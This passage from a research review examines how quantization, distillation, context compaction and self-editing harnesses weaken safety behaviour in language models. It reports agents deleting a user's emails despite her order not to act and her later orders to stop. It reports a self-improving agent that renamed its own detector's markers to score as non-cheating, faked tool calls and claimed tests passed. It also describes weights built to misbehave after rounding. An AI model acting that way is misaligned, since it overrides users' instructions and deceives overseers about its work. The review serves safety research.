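If a model loses 40 per cent of its refusals with a shared scale and 8 per cent with separate scales, separate scales prevent 0.8 of the loss. A fraction above 0.7 means that scales for small groups of channels should help, unless the damage is spread across many layers. A fraction below 0.3 suggests that refusal depends on the high-magnitude channels, and the remedy is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, though some models need both remedies.

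The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Its recommendation was correct for all nine main models and one from a new family. The best repair recovered 97 per cent of the lost refusals, typically using no more than 7 per cent extra memory.

### Preserving refusal in the weights

A quantization method such as GPTQ tries to keep each layer's output close to the original on the calibration text. If x is the input, W the original weights and Q(W) the rounded ones, it tries to make

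‖Wx − Q(W)x‖²

small. Alignment-aware quantization adds a safety term, so that the method also penalizes rounding that changes how the model treats harmful requests. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) uses a contrastive term, a type that rewards likeness to one model and difference from another. *Q-realign* (2026) likewise makes restoring alignment part of the quantization step.

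Other methods repair the model after quantization. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches the safety of a quantized model, and Chhabra and Khalili strengthen the refusal direction in compressed models. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes projecting the quantized weights back into a subspace associated with safe behaviour. Like retraining after pruning, these repairs could also make a model refuse harmless requests.

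The simplest precaution is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the rate of harmful answers significantly after correction for the number of tests. At 4 bits, he found that nothing, including the number of bits per weight, predicted which versions' rates would change, and he recommends testing each version against its original.

As with pruned models, such a test should compare the answers prompt by prompt. In Kaya's free-start test of Llama, 54 prompts got a compliant answer only from the original model and 13 only from the 4-bit version. If rounding were equally likely to shift answers toward compliance or away from it, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in two million tests.

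Kadadekar offers a less demanding first check for developers with many versions to test. It compares the openings and lengths of a model's refusals before and after quantization, because the dangerous versions tended to lose their standard refusal phrases. The check flagged all ten dangerous versions and rated 23 of the other 35 as low risk. But he tuned it on the same data and says other developers must recalibrate it. He also warns that a low-risk rating is not proof that a version is safe.

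An attacker can design weights that misbehave only after rounding, so people who download a quantized model made by someone else have a further reason to test it. The test should use the same software, cache format and temperature as the deployed system. In one example in *Q-resafe*, lowering the temperature of a Llama 2 chat model from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past its refusal.

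## Distillation and the behaviours a student does not inherit

Pruning and quantization alter a model's own weights, whereas distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a student on its answers. The student may never learn the teacher's refusals, or it may start with refusals and lose them during training. There is better evidence for the second case, because the students in recent experiments are mostly small chat models that already refuse harmful requests.

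### What the student has to match

At each position in a training answer, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token. A common form of distillation adjusts the student to lower

L = (1 − α) × L_answer + α × L_teacher.

The first term is the ordinary training loss on a reference answer. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

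L_teacher = Σ p log(p / q).

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and training averages it over all positions. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If a company sells access to a teacher model but hides its probabilities, developers can use only the first term, with the teacher's text as the reference answer.

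Both terms of the distillation loss are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all about cooking, a student that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions can have the same loss as one that fulfils them all. The loss also compares only outputs, so it doesn't capture what the teacher has learned but doesn't output. Training still affects behaviour on other prompts, because the student uses many of the same weights for them.

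### Refusals lost while learning harmless tasks

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models from larger models in the same families: Llama 3.2 3B from an 8-billion-weight model, Gemma 2 2B from a 9-billion one and Qwen2.5 3B from a 7-billion one. They used about 11,400 harmless instructions as training data, such as a request to name easy-to-learn percussion instruments, and set α to 0.5.

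They compared presenting these instructions in a chat format, which adds the special markers that show a chat model where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and in a plain format without them. All the main tests used the chat format, as a released product would. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. One column is for students trained on the same data in chat format without a teacher.

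| Student and test | Before | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

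Distillation in chat format made all three students, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, less safe on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But training without a teacher reduced safety about as much for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Much of the loss therefore comes from further training of any kind. Distillation was clearly more harmful than training without a teacher only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

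The 29.8 per cent rate for Llama in plain format may be unreliable. When the researchers replaced the Kullback–Leibler term with either of two variants, the rate was about 12.5 per cent, almost the same as before training. In chat format, it was still above 26 per cent with both variants.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in plain format and then releasing the student in chat format, but this gives up much of the benefit of distillation. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 when it was distilled in chat format, but only to 23.6 in plain format. Distilling in plain format may also just shift the damage from chat format to plain format. In plain-format tests, the Gemma student distilled this way had a SORRY-Bench rate of 41.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the original. The rates for Llama and Qwen rose by 15 and 13 points.

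### The teacher's format and the student's

To find out which side's formatting mattered, Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and the student different formats:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

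They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their figures don't support this well. Using the chat format only for the student raised the rates by 1.3 and 2.3 points over the original models, while using it for both teacher and student raised them by 27.6 and 35.3. A plain-format teacher seems to have kept Gemma's rate down, since it reached 53.2 per cent in chat format with no teacher. The students with mismatched formats may also have learned less in general, which can't be ruled out because the researchers do not report how well they did on ordinary tasks.

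The teachers may also have contributed to the problem. One results table lists them as fine-tuned. In a separate trial, fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B in chat format raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1 to 46.4 per cent. If the Gemma student learned from such a teacher, it may have copied weakened refusals as well as losing its own.

### Training on refusals can backfire

The obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's refusals of harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, because safety training tends to work less well outside English. They trained three students on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. Some of the test languages, such as Swahili, were not in the training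 data.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 per cent of the test prompts. Over several runs, the increases for Gemma and Qwen were statistically significant, but Llama's was not.

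The researchers partly blame *boundary* answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing in one sentence. Another model classified a third of the training answers as boundary answers. A student trained on these answers without the reasoning behind them may learn to engage with dangerous requests but not where to stop. Removing them made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and more than halved Gemma's increase. It also shrank the training set, which may explain some of the improvement.

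Removing the answers that were not simple refusals did not prevent the loss of other abilities. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 70 per cent to 63 per cent with all the answers, and to 61 per cent with only the simple refusals.

### Equal scores do not mean equal abilities

Developers usually call distillation a success if the student scores about as well as the teacher on the main task. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a similar score on the main task does not show that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent, which accuracy tests had missed.

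Wang's logic is sound, but the evidence is a collection of known cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often the gap is large. Wang also accepts that some losses are harmless and that a student should sometimes differ from its teacher, for example by refusing fewer harmless requests.

Wang proposes that papers include a *Distillation Loss Statement* with eight items. The Llama student from the experiment on chat formatting makes a good test. Its intended use is an assumption here:

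| Item | Entry for the Llama student |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | General chat assistant |
| Primary metric | Match with reference answers: 29.0, compared with the teacher's 30.4 |
| Critical other abilities | Refusing harmful requests |
| Preservation targets | None, since all training prompts were harmless |
| Stress tests | Four sets of harmful requests |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | HarmBench attack success up from 12.2% to 39.8%; refusal of harmless requests unmeasured |
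| Accepted losses | None justified |
| Deployment implication | Needs more safety training before release |

The main score alone would have made this student look like a success. The statement prevents that, but only if the developer thinks to check refusal. It can also understate the loss when the student already had safety training, because Wang defines a loss as a difference between student and teacher. Qwen's SORRY-Bench rate after distillation was only 2.2 points above its teacher's but 4.7 points above its own earlier rate. The statement should therefore also compare the student with the same model before distillation.

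### Using distillation to remove an ability

Because the loss compares only outputs, distillation can also fail to pass on something that developers want to remove. Traces of an unlearned ability often stay in a model's weights, which is why rounding the weights can bring unlearned text back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student would inherit these traces.

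Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model until their outputs nearly matched. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the one copied from the bilingual model relearned it quickly. The one started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model, so it had no hidden Korean ability to recover.

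A model that has never seen the unwanted material is rarely available, so the researchers also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights again relearned much more slowly than their teachers did. Training from random weights is expensive, and a cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random noise.

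A larger a makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. On Gemma 2 2B, it made knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to relearn, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5 per cent.

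A student that starts from random weights will probably lack any safeguard that the teacher never shows on the training prompts.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A student can pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that appear unrelated to them, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call *subliminal learning*. In their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on 10,000 of these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

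Students also inherited harmful traits. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on number lists it generated gave such answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers. Training on its correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even though the researchers had filtered out solutions that showed signs of harmful intent.

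The number lists reliably passed on a preference only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. A theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change in weights, d, and a table of slopes, J, describes how weight changes affect the outputs on some prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction Jᵀ(Jd), whose overlap with d is

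d · Jᵀ(Jd) = ‖Jd‖².

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt. The proof covers only one small step, but it is a reason to be cautious about using distillation to remove abilities. Cloud and colleagues warn that this method might fail if the teacher and student come from similar base models.

Weakened refusal can also pass through harmless data. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals by altering its internal signals, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on its answers to harmless prompts. With Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 4 to 92 per cent in the teacher. It was 60 per cent in the student, compared with 6 per cent in a student of the unaltered teacher. The share of the damage passed on was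 therefore

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61.

Llama 2 7B was more resistant. Its student's rate was 5 per cent when the teacher's was 45 per cent, and 25 per cent when the teacher's was 94 per cent.

### Which behaviours carry over

Some traits also pass between different model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for a business goal. Both versions then answered the same science and general knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B avoided harm in 28 per cent of test scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52 per cent after learning from the other. Ordinary sentences may carry a trait between families more easily than lists of numbers do. But Granite showed little difference when the two teachers were versions of a Mistral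 model.

The students' refusal of harmful requests showed no consistent link to their teacher. This is only weak evidence that refusal doesn't transfer, because the two Qwen teachers differed by only half a point on HarmBench.

Tang and Yen also tried to remove the trait. They excluded from the loss the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different words, which cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 to 10 points. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the gap. Preference optimization after distillation made the students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original Qwen model. Fine-tuning on safety data backfired in one student, raising HarmBench attack success from 21 to 60 per cent.

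Students may copy less of a teacher's competence than developers assume. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. Some students had a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability, and these students often improved most in accuracy. Where a real teacher had a clear influence, it increased the student's agreement with the teacher's mistakes more than with its correct answers. Part of this imbalance is expected, because separately trained models already agree on most correct answers, which leaves less room for that agreement to increase.

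Much less is known about whether a student inherits dormant behaviours, such as a safeguard that acts only on a rare trigger. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed from one agent to another through filtered data, with little change in the student's general test scores. A teacher that misbehaved only after a trigger did not pass on that behaviour, but its training had produced only a weak version of it, so the result does not settle the question.

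## Safety instructions lost when contexts and reasoning are shortened

Context compaction shortens the text a model reads without changing its weights, unlike pruning or quantization. An agent can therefore lose a rule halfway through a task.

### How a conversation becomes a summary

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time, including every tool result. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains what the coding agent Pi does when the conversation gets too long:

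1. After each turn (a user's message and everything the agent does in response), Pi checks whether the conversation is close to the limit of the context window.
2. If it is, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word, usually 5 to 20 turns.
3. Pi sends everything older to a language model in a separate request, which asks for a structured summary with sections such as the goal, progress and key decisions.
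4. Pi puts the summary in place of the older messages, after the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and the agent carries on.

Suppose a user types "suggest emails to delete, but don't delete any until I say so", and the agent then reads 300 emails. The instruction is now the oldest message, far outside the part that Pi keeps word for word. The summary might read "Goal: clear out old newsletters. Progress: 300 emails read, 120 marked for deletion. Next: continue." The agent can continue working from this summary, but it omits the instruction not to delete anything without the user's approval and turns a request for suggestions into a plan to delete.

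*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 real coding sessions in which the conversation was compacted, or shortened into a summary. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary dropped 19 per cent of them. The loss was 6 per cent for instructions about what to build, 36 per cent for those about how to work and 37 per cent for those about what to leave alone. The paper's hypothesis, which fits these results, is that a model writing a summary picks out what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules "only to continue correctly". An agent can often work out a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but a rule such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

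Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary is based on the previous one. In another experiment by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and almost 2.7 from the thirtieth, although the summarization prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. In these runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules didn't cause the cheating to start.

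Task scores were little help in detecting the loss of safety instructions. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to performance.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. In her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 pm while it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted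 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new orders to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but didn't know whether she had missed one. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had broken it, though a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

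### Seven models before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of compaction under controlled conditions. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent completed several harmless tasks and then received a request that would break the rule. The request contained all the necessary information, and the agent had to respond with a single tool call, so a program could check, for example, whether the recipient's address was outside the company.

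Chen tested nine rules three times each, with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows how often the agents took the forbidden action under three of the conditions:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full conversation | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
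| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen notes that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule, but each per-model figure comes from only 27 episodes, so the difference could be chance.

Another language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary contained it and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. These counts include episodes in which Chen deliberately tried to get the rule dropped, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same rates, 0 and 40 per cent. A direct test shows that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary.

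Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model would have no other reason to follow, such as writing emails only in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four banned actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. When a summary drops one of these four rules, the model may still refuse because of its training, which makes the loss a masked deletion. A safety test that uses only obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

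Where the rule is stored also matters. Chen gave three models the same company policies in different places. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. It caused no increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not summarize.

### The summarizer and the agent

A harness can use one model to write the summary and another to act on it. Chen tried all nine combinations of three models, with 15 episodes each:

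| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main experiment evidently came from its summaries, because it broke the rules 53 per cent of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Every agent did much better with GLM's summaries. But with DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33 to 93 per cent depending on the agent, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure.

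When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. The main experiment deliberately used a tight limit, so its 30 per cent violation rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary products. But the problem also occurred with an existing summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 per cent of 20 episodes and GLM in 70 per cent.

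### Repeating the inbox incident in a laboratory

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Yue's account. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens using Pi's summarization prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

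The researchers prepared 20 compacted conversations and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." None of the phrases approved a deletion.

| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was lost (37 per cent, which is close to Chen's figure). The 8 per cent is very uncertain because those 25 sessions came from only five summaries. The 13 deletions that happened after the rule was restated are better evidence that having the rule in the context is not always enough.

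### Why the two studies disagree about surviving rules

Chen's agents made one decision after compaction, whereas the inbox agents could continue for hundreds of turns, and a single deletion at any point counted as a failure. If an agent that can see the rule has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, a one-step test will usually find nothing. Over 30 steps, the chance of at least one violation is

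1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 per cent. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they placed a rule right after the summary and made a single request, the same gpt-oss-120b followed it 99.7 per cent of the time, not counting unclear responses.

The rules also differed in how the agent could check them. It can check a ban on outside emails by looking at the address, but to follow "don't act until I tell you to", it has to judge whether the user has given permission. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

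A summary can also change the agent's goal. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails. If the user then restates the rule, the agent has two conflicting instructions.

Some of the 13 failures may have had nothing to do with compaction. Before compaction, the agent was still partway through the inbox, and deleting emails would be a more natural next step once it had read them all. The researchers had no comparison group that reached this stage with its full history, and no other experiment has separated these possible explanations. The clearest measure of the missing rule's effect is the drop from 30 to 13, because both groups started from the same summaries and inboxes.

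### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy is *constraint pinning*. The harness copies the rules into a protected list, excludes the list from summarization, and inserts it word for word after every compaction. It also checks that the rules are still in the context. With pinning, violations fell to zero in all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99 per cent of 84 permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full conversation.

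Pinning works only if something identifies the rules first. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules, depending on the type of conversation, while ordinary compaction kept 17 per cent on average. Telling the summarizer in its prompt to preserve every constraint helped much less. In chat conversations, it raised the share of rules kept from 1 per cent to 25 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 per cent to 38 per cent with a Qwen3 model.

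The 17 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday use. The researchers inserted rules into long, unrelated conversations, and two of the compaction methods did not use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent of instructions survived in real sessions. However, the separate list did worst on rules about what an agent may do, such as a ban on sending emails, and missed about one in eight of them.

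Keeping the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen showed that GLM-5.1 could follow a rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. But in tests by Wang and colleagues with about 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b followed the rules only 73 per cent of the time, even though nothing had been removed. Pinning a rule may help partly because it moves the rule closer to the current request.

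Users can put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads. rulestack's *What survives /compact in Claude Code* describes a small informal test in which the project's main rules file came back after all eight compactions. But the text of a skill, an optional set of instructions that the agent had loaded earlier, was missing after two.

A harness can also save space without summarizing the user's messages. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a method that lets an agent replace old tool results with short notes and keep the originals in an archive, while protecting everything the user had written. In one debugging case, the final prompt was about 232,000 tokens instead of 912,000. The method saved no space on a different kind of task, and with so few cases it's hard to tell how well it works in general.

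All these methods keep a rule in the agent's context, but the agent can still break it, as the 13 failures show. A ban on deletion is safer if the delete tool cannot run without approval.

### Compressing a request into vectors

Some systems shorten text with an *encoder* instead of summarizing it. The encoder converts a passage into a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model reads in place of the original tokens. Developers train the encoder so that the model can reconstruct the original text from the vectors.

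These systems normally compress long documents and leave the user's question as text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the whole request to find out whether preserving its meaning would also preserve refusal. They tested two kinds of encoder. ICAE produces a fixed number of vectors, while ARC produces more vectors for longer texts. The table shows refusal rates on the researchers' own harmful prompts and on HarmBench:

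| Model and encoder | Own prompts, as text | Own prompts, as vectors | HarmBench, as text | HarmBench, as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 47.5% |

Refusals fell in every case, but the models tested were small and older. The results also don't show that compressing a document has the same effect when the harmful question stays as text.

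Nguyen and Lin then measured the signals inside the two models that used ICAE. Harmful requests pushed those signals strongly along the refusal direction when the models received them as text and refused them, but not when the models received the same requests as vectors. The researchers hypothesize that training an encoder only to preserve meaning does nothing to make it preserve whatever triggers refusal. They did not test this by training an encoder with a different goal.

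They did partly repair the two ICAE models without retraining them. They added "(This violates your AI safety guidelines)" to a set of prompts and calculated how much this changed the vectors on average. They then added a multiple of that change to new requests:

new vector = old vector + a × p × average change,

where a sets the strength and p is a small classifier's estimate that the vector contains something unsafe. At the highest strength tested, Mistral's refusal rate on HarmBench returned to 57.5 per cent, and refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero. The models had therefore not lost the ability to refuse. But the repair may work by adding a new warning, so it doesn't prove that compression had removed an equivalent one. It also requires a fixed number of vectors, so it can't be used directly with ARC.

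### Shortening the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and developers try to shorten it to reduce costs. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when developers shorten the reasoning. They compared four methods on Qwen3-8B: L1, which trains a model to control the length of its reasoning; a prompt to "Be concise"; TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning; and their own preference optimization, which used pairs of answers where the better one was also shorter.

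| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Accuracy across 29 languages | Unanswerable questions recognized | Average reasoning on harmful requests (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1 (Exact version) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 553 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
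| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
| Preference optimization | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1 made the model clearly less safe while improving its accuracy in other languages and its ability to recognize unanswerable questions. The smaller drops of three or four points in safe responses, measured on 400 requests, could be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call conjecture. Training a model to reason briefly may overwrite weights that its safety training relied on, or shorter reasoning may leave the model less room to consider whether a request is harmful. Neither explains the drop of about six points with the instruction "Be concise", which changed no weights and made the reasoning on harmful requests longer. That drop may be partly chance.

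Shorter reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe. After the same preference optimization, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used an average of 376 tokens to reason about harmful requests, down from 1,378, and its share of safe responses rose from 71.5 to 82.2 per cent.

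## Self-improving agents and overlapping safeguards

Context compaction can drop a rule from one conversation, but an agent that edits its own harness can drop the rule from every later conversation, because each one starts with the edited harness.

### An agent that removed its detector's markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code while the language model inside it stays fixed. Over 80 rounds of editing, the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

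The paper's appendix describes a separate run with a different goal, which was to get the agent to edit itself until it stopped faking tool calls. When a conversation grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect the fakes, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in the log at each real tool call. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2, for a log with no fakes and real tool use throughout.

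One version reached a score of 2 after two edits. It had replaced the markers with a record in a different format, although the instructions said not to change them. The detector looked for the old markers and found none, but the underlying problem remained. A comment beside the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers", so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the edit for tidying. Another version scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting fake tool calls from the model's output, so anyone choosing by score would have picked the version that cheated.

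The researchers had hidden the detector itself from the agent, and they found that cheating was more common when the detector was visible. But the detector depended on markers in code that the agent could edit. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes another self-improving agent, whose design avoids this weakness. A fixed core runs and scores the agent's solutions, and it rejects any edit to its own files before grading. This protects the scoring code from the agent but doesn't correct the developers' mistakes. Two of the hidden test sets had flaws that agents could have exploited for a full round.

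Removing the markers raised the score directly, much as deleting a failing test does for a coding agent. Many safeguards barely affect the score, and whether the loop removes them depends on its details.

### How the loop decides what to keep

In each round, a *proposer*, usually a language model, reads records of earlier runs and writes a changed copy (the *child*) of the current harness (the *parent*). In the most common design, a child that passes the acceptance gate on a batch of tasks becomes the next parent.

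Some systems use other rules to decide which changes to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, and uses scores only to set how likely each version is to have children of its own. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of such systems, describes a filtering stage that can also reject edits for wasting tokens. A safety rule that rarely matters could look like a waste of tokens.

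*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) uses no score gate. A child harness only has to pass basic checks, such as completing a trial run and staying within a limit on added lines. Deleted lines don't count towards the limit, so it doesn't restrict the deletion of safeguards. Even so, one harness grew from 49 lines to 430 in five rounds and gained an independent review step. Self-improvement can add checks as well as remove them, at least when the checks help solve tasks.

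### Four rules against one harm

So and colleagues studied what happens when several safeguards prevent the same harm. Their main experiments use AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The agent keeps notes with login details, and in some tasks, the traps, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login. The task never requires that login. A program checks whether the agent then uses or changes the other user's account. The starting harness has four rules:

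- **Owner label.** Each note begins with the name of the user it belongs to.
- **Matching.** The agent looks up the requester's own login and uses a noted login only if the two match.
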